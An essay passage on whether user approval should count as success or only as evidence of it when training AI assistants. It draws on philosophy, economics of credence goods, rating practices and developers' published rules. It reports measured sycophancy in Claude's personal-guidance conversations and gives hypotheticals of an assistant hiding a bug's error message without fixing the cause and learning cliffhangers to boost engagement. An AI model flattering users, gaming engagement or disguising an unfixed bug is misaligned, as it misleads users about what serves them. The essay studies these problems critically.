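Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, apply the criticism more widely. They use the term "alignment myopia" for focusing on what users prefer in the moment and paying too little attention to later consequences. They compare the immediate benefits of AI with its possible long-term harms to people's thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of identity and agency. They include productivity tasks in this concern, citing a year-long study of cancer specialists who at first became more productive working with AI but whose expertise gradually eroded. Ratings would have reflected the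 early gain much more easily than the slow loss.

In this example, the specialists may have been right to approve of each piece of work. The harm was to their skills, and a doctor close to retirement might reasonably accept it. Approval can therefore be good evidence that a task succeeded but poor evidence that the user is better off, and developers need to decide which of these they want to measure.

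Denton and colleagues draw mostly on other people's research, and some of the social effects they describe are still speculative. They acknowledge that model behaviour isn't the only cause of the harms they discuss, and that researchers find it hard to separate its effects from other influences on people's lives. Their comparison with recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites, rests on a longer record. Early versions were built to increase clicks and likes. When companies realised that these often conflicted with users' longer-term interests, many began to aim for "long-term value", but they usually measured it by whether people kept using the site. That is still a measure of engagement, so the longer time horizon does little to solve the problem.

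### What the developers' rules require

Two of the largest AI developers have published rules that partly reflect this view. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, states that helpfulness does not mean pleasing the user. Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and should avoid flattering them or encouraging them to use it more than is good for them. People should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

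The constitution allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

To avoid imposing Anthropic's own idea of a good life, Askell and colleagues want Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. For example, they say people generally see flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. These are platitudes in Hausman's sense, with the same limits. They rule out praising a terrible business plan but don't settle how many times to warn someone about a merely risky one. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*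 (2026), Amanda Askell describes telling people things that are hard to hear, without harshness, as a way of showing them care.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the company's rules, describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that version also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages the assistant from behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on it. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should respond when a question rests on a false or unsupported premise. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that an earlier and much larger expansion of the document also aimed to reduce flattery.

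These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, about three-quarters of which concerned health, careers, relationships or money. It used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, such as giving more praise than an idea deserved or backing down when challenged. According to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The relationship figure may be less exact than it looks, because Claude and the classifier have only one side of a quarrel. Anthropic used the findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

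### Paternalism and the final say

If approval is only evidence, an assistant could have grounds to disregard it. Critics worry that this invites paternalism, with assistants lecturing people who wanted sympathy and companies spreading their own ideas about how to live. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the well-being mode for themselves and could leave it or overrule the assistant at any time. The assistant would also briefly explain any disagreement, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals.

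Suppose a user in coach mode decides to lend most of their savings to a friend whose restaurant is failing. The assistant explains why this looks unwise, the user asks for a loan agreement anyway, and the assistant drafts a good one. The user has the final say over what the assistant does. But on the evidential view, neither the user's decision nor a thumbs-up for the draft settles whether the loan is good for them.

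It isn't obvious, then, why someone who holds the evidential view should let the user overrule the assistant. Hausman thinks there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are poor evidence of what will benefit people, and the wish to make this loan may be one of them. One answer is Mill's point that people generally know their own lives best, but that answer would weaken if assistants got much better at predicting what people will regret. A stronger answer is that the money belongs to the user, who is entitled to risk it even if the assistant is right. The user's choice then limits what the assistant may do, regardless of its value as evidence, but it doesn't make the loan a success.

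If the mode is optional, the people who would benefit most from a coach may be the least likely to choose one. A user who enjoys constant reassurance has little reason to look for a mode that provides less of it. Anderson and colleagues accept this drawback by leaving the ordinary mode as the default. They also admit that making the mode opt-in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people.

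Users also wouldn't choose the coach's goal, because the company would decide which results to measure. A coach trained to minimise regret might discourage a move abroad that the user would have been glad to try even if it failed. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode optimises for. Denton and colleagues similarly ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and according to which values. Disclosure would let users reject a company's idea of well-being, but they would still need a way to substitute their own.

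The published rules differ in how much they let the user decide. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can object to how a user wants to fix a bug, but should then try to fix it that way. OpenAI placed the Model Spec's section on real-world ties at the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, so a user who has thought hard about it and wants an AI as their main confidant can't switch that section off.

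Such an arrangement might pass Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection, although Claude should also consider whether the dependence is in the person's interest. The test is close to informed approval, and people could use it whether they think considered endorsement makes an arrangement good for the person or is only strong evidence that it is. The two sides would disagree about what Claude should do only if Claude had good reason to think the person was wrong even after careful reflection.

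## The view that it depends on the task, and how to sort tasks

Most requests never raise that kind of disagreement, and people can usually tell a matter of taste from a matter of fact without first deciding what makes a life go well. Defenders of the mixed view still have to explain why user approval is the goal in some tasks and only evidence of success in others.

### Standards that come with a role

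*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters in RLHF usually judge something like how well a response follows the instructions, which they can do without wanting the response for themselves. A rater who hates aubergines can still tell which of two aubergine recipes is clearer. The paper calls these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, because they are about whether something is good as a thing of its kind, such as a good bread knife. It therefore disputes the description, common among engineers, of RLHF as a way to make a model satisfy people's preferences.

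On this account, preferences are data from which a model can learn a standard, and the model should meet that standard. The right standard depends on the system's role, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in the system to negotiate it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) has since repeated the point about raters, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) has added that a role's standards may sometimes override what people prefer.

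Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account allows for tasks in which the role's own standard is to please the user, so it differs from the view that approval is only ever evidence. The standards of many roles refer to what the customer likes. A good hairdresser gives clients the cut they want, while a good dentist won't pull a healthy tooth just because the patient asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to help someone who has them.

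They don't list those tasks, but they say where a single score based on preferences can work. In narrow activities such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how much comfort they would give up to save an hour, so one number can represent what they want. A general-purpose assistant needs a broader standard, which they call the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It puts the user's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and takes other people into account. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best.

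This ideal is incomplete, as those who proposed it admit. A user and a company might agree that the assistant should act like a good editor but disagree about whether a good editor would cut the first chapter.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, had already made a similar proposal about kinds of conversation. Scientific discussion has to separate fact from opinion, and public political discussion has to be civil. Creative storytelling aims at originality, so truth need not matter much. Standards can also vary within one kind of conversation. A school textbook may simplify in ways a journal article may not, because the textbook is meant to give beginners a basic understanding.

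### What developers ask of raters

Coyne also holds a mixed view, but for a different reason. He distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority, and he thinks the right role depends on what kind of standard applies to the question. Some questions, such as whether a dose is toxic, have answers that don't depend on what anyone believes. For others, such as whether a word is offensive, what a community thinks determines the answer. There are also questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter.

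A company that knows which role it wants raters to play can better decide how to use them. Coyne identifies four consequences for each role, and he treats evidence about facts separately from evidence about a community's attitudes.

| Purpose of the ratings | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To extend the designers' judgment | People who tend to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers | A yes-or-no verdict is usually enough |
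| To supply evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree with each other | A yes-or-no verdict is usually enough |
| To supply evidence about a community's attitudes | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't treat disagreement as error | Keep the percentages |
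| To exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't treat disagreement as error | Majority rule is a starting point, but fairness may require something else |

Suppose a company's raters split 60 to 40 over whether a joke about priests is offensive. If the company wants to know what the public thinks, the split is the finding, and reporting only "offensive" throws away information. But if the raters split 60 to 40 over whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, at least 40% of them are wrong, and the company should find raters who know pharmacology.

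Companies can defeat their own purposes by mixing these roles, for example by removing raters who disagree with the designers when the ratings are meant to reflect community standards. Vague instructions cause a related problem. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a request for company policy, a personal opinion or the community's view. He suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, advised anyone who collects labels from people to decide at the start whether to record the raters' own beliefs or have raters apply one belief that the guidelines spell out. Using RLHF doesn't remove the need for this decision. *What Do People Actually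 Want From AI?* points out that the technique treats a deep moral commitment and a passing preference the same way.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting rating into separate dimensions and handling each in the way that suits it. Even "helpfulness" covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. He would ask knowledgeable raters about medicine dosages and consult community attitudes about offensive lyrics. He would have a representative group decide whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. The election had a winner, but in his view choosing whether to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy as well as one of fact.

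Coyne mostly leaves tone to the designers because, he argues, no tone is objectively correct and the product belongs to the company. That is reasonable for an assistant's default tone. It is much less convincing once a user has asked for a condolence note without flowery language, since the user then has a better claim than the company to decide the tone. Coyne is writing about raters, and his scheme doesn't consider the person who made the request separately.

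### Three questions for sorting tasks

Developers still need a way to tell when the user's approval is the standard. The following questions combine the arguments so far, but none of the philosophers or researchers discussed proposes them as a set.

1. Could an informed, unmanipulated user be satisfied although the task had failed?
2. If the user later changed their mind, would they say "I was wrong" or "my taste has changed"?
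3. Does the result lie outside the conversation, or fall on other people?

The question about the informed user is useful only if that user doesn't already know whether the answer is correct. So the user should know everything the answer says, how the assistant produced it and what else it might have written, but not an expert's verdict on it. The parent with the sore back could know all this and still be satisfied with the false answer about ibuprofen, so in that case approval is only evidence of success. If someone laughs at a joke under the same conditions, it's hard to see what they could have got wrong.

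Asking how the user would describe a change of mind draws on a distinction Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make between two kinds of preference change. Sometimes people want something different because they have learned more, and the new preference corrects the old one. At other times their values drift, or they deliberately take up a new way of life, and the new preferences are no better informed than the old. A user who loved a poem in March and finds it sentimental in June may simply have changed. But if they were happy with a tenancy agreement in March and learned in June that it let the landlord evict them, they were wrong in March. The answer is less clear when both kinds of change happen together, as when someone takes a poetry course, learns a lot and comes to like different poems.

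A result outside the chat is only a warning sign that approval may not be the goal itself. A bedtime story has its effect in a child's bedroom, and the family's enjoyment can still be the whole point. But when the result happens elsewhere, users often give their rating before it does. When the result affects other people, their interests count too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy an AI that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, which would fairly measure their enjoyment but leave out the writers who own the copyright.

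All three questions are about the user's aim, which the topic of a request often doesn't reveal. For example, the pharmacy lecturer who wants a plausible wrong answer for a test is asking about the same drugs as the parent.

### Whether the user can check

Whether approval constitutes success is a different question from whether the user can tell if the task succeeded, though people often confuse the two. Economists have studied the second question for decades. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first, because a shopper can look them over before buying, and wine as an example of the second, because nobody knows how a bottle tastes until they open it. In 1973 Michael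 Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them, such as many repairs and medical treatments. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) also gives the example of a taxi ride in a strange city, where the passenger arrives but can't be sure that the driver took the shortest route.

Economists use the term "credence good" in two slightly different ways. In one, buyers can see how well things turned out but don't know what they needed. A driver can tell that the car now runs, but not whether it needed a new gearbox. In the other, buyers know what they want but can't see whether they got it, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly.

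Answers from an assistant can be credence goods in both ways. A programmer may see that the program works again without knowing whether the assistant had to rewrite 300 lines to fix it. Someone who asks for a will may know that it must be valid, but they can't tell whether the one they get is. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies the idea to language models. When people rely on a model for medical, financial or legal knowledge, it replaces an expert whose expertise they can't adequately evaluate.

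The economic research also suggests how much buyers lose when they can't check. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. In their own experiment, 936 participants played buyers and sellers, and only the sellers knew whether a buyer needed the expensive treatment or the cheap one. Requiring sellers to provide a treatment that solved the problem made the market work much better. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, so that sellers could build a reputation, made little difference. Customers' opinions can help, though. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes.

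Customers of credence services often rate the parts they can judge. *Online Reviews of Credence Service Providers* (2021) found that many claims in reviews of doctors and similar professionals were about qualities patients can observe, such as promptness, rather than knowledge. Likewise, the parent who gave the ibuprofen answer a thumbs-up could tell that it was clear and friendly.

These categories describe when a buyer can find out about quality, not what quality is. Wine and car batteries are both experience goods, but a drinker who enjoys a bottle has got what they wanted from it, while a battery that fails in January is bad however much its owner likes it. We therefore have to sort tasks both by when the user can find out how good the result is and by whether the user's approval is what makes it good.

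| | The user can check | The user can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval constitutes success | A joke for the user's own amusement | A tattoo design that the user wants to go on liking |
| Approval is evidence of success | A seven-letter word for a river mouth | Whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin |

The user choosing a tattoo wants a design they will still like in twenty years, and no expert can overrule them if they do. They can't check that later approval yet. Their enthusiasm today is only a prediction of it, and people sometimes predict their own tastes badly. For this task, delayed approval is the goal itself, whereas in other tasks it is usually just better evidence of success.

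The joke and the word puzzle look alike in a company's records, since a thumbs-up is reliable for both. They differ when another source disagrees with the user. If a program counts the letters and finds eight, the user has made a mistake, but if a model that predicts humour gives a low score to a joke that made the user laugh hard, the model is wrong. A company that treated the two tasks alike would have no principle for deciding whether to believe the user or the other source.

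Whether someone can check also depends on who they are and how much trouble they will take. The parent could have phoned a pharmacist.

### Seven requests

A joke that a user wants for their own amusement passes every test for constitutive approval. They can know exactly how the joke works and still laugh, and if they groan at it next year, their sense of humour has changed. But if the joke is for a best man's speech, it has to amuse the guests, and the user's laughter is only evidence that they will laugh too.

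Role-play depends on the aim in the same way. Someone playing a detective for fun wants an enjoyable evening, and can say whether they had one. Someone rehearsing a job interview wants to be ready for it, and an easy, flattering interviewer may be pleasant but prepare them poorly. Whether an assistant should take part is a separate question from whether the role-play succeeds, because some content is unacceptable however satisfied the user is. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe *AI Dungeon*, an online adventure game whose text generator sometimes responded to players' prompts with sexual stories about children.

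If the user wants an interview, a cover letter has to make a good impression on the employer, and the user's opinion of the letter is evidence of whether it will. Recruiters could give better evidence. A rejection doesn't prove that the letter was bad, because the employer may already have had someone in mind. The employer's approval also isn't the only standard, since the user should never send a letter that invents a degree, even if it might impress the employer.

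A user who asks for a contract clause may never learn whether the task succeeded. Suppose a small bakery asks for a clause that lets it charge a café for late payment. The clause succeeds if it would hold up in a dispute under the law that applies. If the café always pays on time, the bakery could be content for years with a clause that no court would enforce, even though a lawyer could find the fault in an afternoon. Even delayed approval would therefore be weak evidence of success.

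A user who uploads a photograph of a rash wants to know what it is and what to do about it. If the assistant mistakes a fungal infection for eczema and suggests a steroid cream, the cream may reduce the redness while the infection spreads. The user would then be even more pleased with the answer after a few days than at first. A user may also credit a cream that did nothing, because many rashes clear up without treatment.

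A bug fix is only partly easier to check. The user can run the program and see that the error message is gone, but the assistant may have hidden the message without removing the cause, so that the program still saves the wrong totals. An automatic test could catch this if someone had written one that checked the totals. Either way, the user's approval is only evidence of success, and its value depends on how closely the user looks.

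Students who ask for tutoring usually want to understand something or pass an exam, but how much they feel they have learned can differ greatly from how much they have actually learned. *The Jigsaw teaching method compared to traditional teaching* reports a randomised trial of a method in which each student learns one part of a topic and teaches it to the others. In the trial, 87% of students taught traditionally thought the teaching would improve their grades, compared with 42% of the jigsaw group, but the two groups' test results were not very different. In the survey behind *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it.

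A company can't correct for this just by scoring lectures lower, because the bias doesn't always favor lectures. The medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The researchers suggest that these students were more experienced and may have been better at judging their own learning. A student who just wants a pleasant hour talking about the Romans may be the best judge of whether it went well.

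### Answers that mix both kinds

Suppose the hedgehog was a success and the child now wants a story about a *Tyrannosaurus* who learns to share, which the parent says should also teach her something about dinosaurs. The assistant writes a story in which the *Tyrannosaurus* has two fingers on each hand, eats mostly ferns, and plays with a *Stegosaurus*. The family loves it, and they are the authorities on whether it was fun. But *Tyrannosaurus* ate meat, and their enjoyment has no bearing on that fact.

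The facts in a story matter because children remember them. In *Do cavies talk?*, Ganea, Canfield and colleagues (2014) showed children aged three to five picture books about unfamiliar animals. Some heard plain factual language, and others heard language that gave the animals human thoughts and feelings. According to *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, a review that discusses the study, children learned the facts from both kinds of book, but those who heard the human-like version were more likely to think that real animals feel proud or have friends. A child could likewise learn about the ferns from the dinosaur story, and might also come to believe that dinosaurs shared their toys.

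Some departures from fact are acceptable. The parent knows that the dinosaur has to talk in order to apologise. The friendship with the *Stegosaurus* is harder to judge, since the two animals lived about 80 million years apart. The inaccuracy may not matter if the parent only wanted a few facts along the way, but it does matter if the child is preparing a school talk about which dinosaurs lived together.

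Economists have dealt with the same kind of mixture. In *Credence Services*, Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014) give the example of a restaurant meal. Diners can see the price before they order and judge the taste while they eat, but even afterwards they can't tell whether the ingredients were organic. Most products combine all three kinds of quality, so it makes more sense to classify the qualities than the products. Coyne's advice to split ratings into dimensions applies the same approach to answers. A company could ask the family about the fun and someone who knows palaeontology about the ferns, then use the two verdicts differently in training.

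Coyne accepts that his proposal to split an answer into parts doesn't settle how much each part should count. He points out that any single score already weights the parts, whether or not anyone chose the weights. The user's aim often helps to decide them. A wedding speech must get the names right, because no amount of humor makes up for calling the groom by the wrong name. In the dinosaur story, a parent might accept one wrong date in exchange for a much better plot.

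Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect many real conversations to cross the boundaries between their three kinds, and give political satire as an example. A sketch about a minister who cheated on his expenses may be funny largely because he did it. If he didn't, the audience may still laugh, but the sketch fails as satire, and a rater who scored the humour without knowing the facts would miss this.

### The objection that the boundary is too blurred

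Critics could reply that a distinction this complicated is no use to a company that handles millions of requests a day. The assistant often can't tell whether a joke is for the user or for a wedding. Tasks also change partway through, as when a chat about favourite films turns into a request for help with a film-school application.

Much of this blur comes from trying to put whole requests in one category. "A dinosaur story" is hard to classify as a whole, but its plot is fairly clearly a matter of approval and the dinosaur's diet a matter of fact. A boundary can also be useful without being sharp. People disagree about when evening becomes night, but drivers still know to turn on their headlights at midnight. The contract clause and the private joke are similarly clear cases.

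When it is unclear whether a request is a matter of taste or fact, an assistant can ask what the answer is for. Someone who requests a horoscope may want some fun, or may be deciding whether to postpone an operation. When asking isn't practical, the developer can compare how much harm each possible mistake could do. If the developer wrongly treats a matter of taste as a matter of fact, the user gets a duller horoscope, but can notice and complain. If it wrongly treats a matter of fact as one of taste, the user may be delighted and never find out what went wrong. It is therefore safer to treat approval only as evidence of success when a mistake could do serious harm. When little is at stake, the same caution would only give the developer an excuse to overrule people's tastes.

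It matters who sorts the tasks, because a company could present its own preferences as facts and so bring back the paternalism that critics fear. This is one reason for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to want people outside the company to have a say in the standards. Users also need a simple way to correct the classification, and in most cases they can just state their aim.

The objection is hardest to answer when people ask for advice about their own lives. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't rely on asking whether they would later change their mind, because parenthood may change what they care about. If they are glad ten years later, they may have been right, or they may have become someone who would be glad either way. Parts of the request are still easy to sort. The parental leave an employer must offer is a matter of fact, while only the user can say how much they mind losing their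 weekends. For the decision as a whole, the ideal of a good assistant suggests judging the help rather than the choice. A company could check whether the assistant got the leave rules right, raised considerations the user had missed, and left the decision to them.

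## Whether enjoyment can be mistaken in entertainment and creative writing

Someone who asks an assistant for a silly limerick about their cat wants to be amused, and they know whether the limerick amused them. If approval is ever the same thing as success, it should be in this case.

In *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, David Sobel (2019) argues that in what he calls matters of mere taste, such as whether to wear flannel or cotton pyjamas, preferring an option gives you a reason to choose it, even though nothing makes that preference correct. If a friend who is bringing dessert asks what you would like, "salted caramel" is a complete answer. It would be odd for the friend to demand a further reason for liking it and, if you had none, to conclude that any other flavour would do just as well.

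Many philosophers deny that liking something can by itself count in its favor, partly because tastes are arbitrary. If you like chocolate ice cream, you might just as easily have liked vanilla, so they doubt that your liking it matters. The objection resembles an argument in Plato's *Euthyphro* that an act can't become right just because a god likes it. Sobel replies that this argument persuades us only because we are already sure that some acts are wrong, whatever any god likes. We have no such conviction about ice cream, so a preference for one flavor can't be mistaken.

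Others say that the reason to choose salted caramel is the pleasure it gives, not the preference itself. Sobel points out that Derek Parfit, who held roughly this view, explained the pleasure as liking a sensation, and thought people have no reason to like the sensations they do. What a person has reason to choose therefore still depends on their own favourable response. Some philosophers dispute even the food examples, including Chen (2011), who argues in *Matters of Taste Are Not "Mere Matters of Taste"* against the view that reasons and judgments about the taste of food depend on our own tastes.

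Sobel limits his claim. The preference has to rest on an accurate understanding of what the options are like, much as informed desire theories require. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that a life spent counting blades of grass would be a waste however much someone liked it. His clearest cases are simple colours, sounds and flavours, but a short story is more complicated. A reader can miss a clue, a joke or a borrowed plot, so liking a story may not be comparable to liking a flavour of ice cream.

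### Practised judges

The best-known case for a standard is in *Of the Standard of Taste*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. His standard is the joint verdict of good judges, people with good sense and an eye for fine detail who have practised, made many comparisons and put aside their prejudices. Hume discusses the opposing view that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling, unlike a belief, doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. He answers that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton.

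David Hume illustrates an eye for detail with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather while the other detects iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. A practised reader of detective stories may likewise notice that the murderer's alibi is copied from a famous novel. A newcomer who misses this may enjoy the story more, because the ending surprises them.

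Hume also warns that a first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought", and that some florid writing pleases at first but soon grows tiresome. Users usually give a thumbs-up while still in that first excitement, which is a reason to prefer approval given later. This reason applies even if nobody defers to critics.

Even Hume's standard ultimately rests on enjoyment. He thinks the rules of good writing are generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages, and that something critics call a fault isn't one if readers enjoy it. He also accepts that some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and it would be pointless to argue them out of it. So even if all the best judges praised a history of Rome, it wouldn't be a good response to a twenty-year-old who wanted love poems.

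Mill argued that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if all or almost all the people who had experienced both preferred it. Sobel objects that if most experienced whisky drinkers prefer one whisky, the equally experienced minority have no reason to defer to them. Mill's test is more convincing against people who know only one of the options. Someone who has read only chatbot thrillers can't judge whether they are better than Dickens, but can still report enjoying them.

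Sobel mentions a milder reading of Mill that avoids the problem. Most people who know apples prefer crisp ones, so we call crisp apples good. Someone who prefers mealy apples can agree that they are bad apples and still be better off eating one.

### Which of the two the user requested

"I enjoyed it" describes the reader's experience, while "it is good" is a claim about the work that other readers can dispute. Readers often enjoy thrillers they consider trash and admire novels they never finish.

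A commuter who asks for a ghost story to read on the train wants to enjoy it. A student who asks for help with a ghost story for a magazine wants it to be good, or at least good enough for the editor, and the student's enjoyment is only evidence of that. Someone who pastes in a poem and asks whether it is good is also asking about quality, so praise that delights them can still be a bad answer.

Experiments on AI writing have mostly tested its quality. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and AI models from 2024 write passages of up to 450 words. Each passage was in the style of a celebrated author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of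 passages, one human and one AI. They chose the one they thought was better written, without knowing which was which.

When the models had only instructions and sample passages to work from, general readers chose the AI passage 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The trained writers strongly preferred the human one. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the verdicts of the same 28 experts and reports that the majority favoured the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then further trained a separate version of one model, GPT-4o, on that author's complete works. After this training, both groups preferred the AI passages, the trained writers an estimated 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

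The trained writers agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers scored 0.41 before the extra training and 0.67 after it, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. Hume's joint verdict requires this kind of agreement. But the writers had come through similar programmes, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same rules. We would expect low agreement among general readers if each was reporting a personal taste.

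The judges' explanations also differed. Lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow, while experts discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' inner lives. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences, were "so unbearably long". That complaint would be enough to show the passage had failed if the judge had asked for something pleasant to read, but if they had asked for an imitation of Wallace, the long sentences might be a sign of success.

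Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers about their choices after telling them which passages were AI-generated. One worried that they had mostly looked for readability and passed over something more original. That writer was using their own standards to correct a judgment of quality. Another was "pretty horrified" at having failed to recognise AI writing. That mistake was about who wrote the passage, not how well it reads.

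Different readers may want different things from fiction. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and the verdicts of 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories that person would prefer, using features such as sentence length and coherence. The readers fell into two groups. Most lay readers gave more weight to readability and rich language, and most experts to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the rise and fall of emotion. Marco and colleagues argue that what counts as good writing depends on the reader. Their results fit that view but also Hume's, because a model of what people prefer can't show whether one group is failing to notice something.

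A *New York Times* quiz came closer to measuring enjoyment by having people choose which of two passages read better to them. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text (FlowingData, 2026). FlowingData cautions that the passages were short and isolated, so they didn't have to hold together for long. A user could enjoy every page of a long story and still feel let down by the ending.

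### Enjoyment that rests on a false belief

Sobel's condition that people should know what the options are really like is harder to apply to art than to ice cream. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. The more they liked a poem, the more likely they were to think a human had written it. In other parts of the experiment, telling participants who the author was affected ratings by about as much as the gap between poems people guessed were human and poems they guessed were AI.

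The same pattern appeared in an online test of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. People judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Even among those who disliked AI art most, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it. These figures don't show whether people liked a picture because they thought it was human-made or thought so because they liked it, though the poetry ratings show that a belief about the author can change how much people like the same poem.

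A reader's approval of a machine-written poem is mistaken by their own standards only if they would stop caring for the poem on learning that a machine wrote it. An assistant's own users rarely make this mistake, because they know who wrote the poem. But if a husband gives his wife a chatbot's poem on their anniversary and says he wrote it, her delight may depend almost entirely on a false belief.

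### Wanting one more chapter

People can also know exactly what they are reading and still regret how much of it they read. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

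They model a person as having an impulsive side, which responds only to the next item, and a reflective side, which cares about the whole session. They had online platforms in mind, but the model also fits an assistant that tells a detective serial in short chapters at bedtime. It has four quantities:

- v is the value of a chapter to the user's reflective side, as long as that side is still interested.
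- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in that time, such as sleep.
- q is the chance, after each chapter, that the reflective side wants another.
- p is the chance that a chapter hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes straight on to the next one.

The reflective side's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) chapters on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the user reads on only because of the hooks, for another p/(1 − p) chapters on average. Each of these costs W and gives nothing back. So the averages are

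chapters read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so interest lasts five chapters on average. The assistant then learns to end its chapters on stronger cliffhangers, which raises p.

| Chance that a chapter hooks the user (p) | Average chapters read | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
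| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

If p rises further, the user can expect to lose sleep for no overall gain, so they stop opening the serial. The company would see reading climb steadily and then collapse.

Better stories could produce the same increase. Without hooks, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 also brings the average to ten chapters, but the net benefit is 10 instead of 0. A company that counts only chapters can't tell these two users apart.

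A cliffhanger can still be good under the model, because a gripping chapter may also be more enjoyable. In one of the paper's examples, a stronger pull goes with greater benefit up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. That is usually reasonable, but someone who loved every minute of staying up late with a thriller might disapprove the next morning only because they grew up believing that novels are a waste of time.

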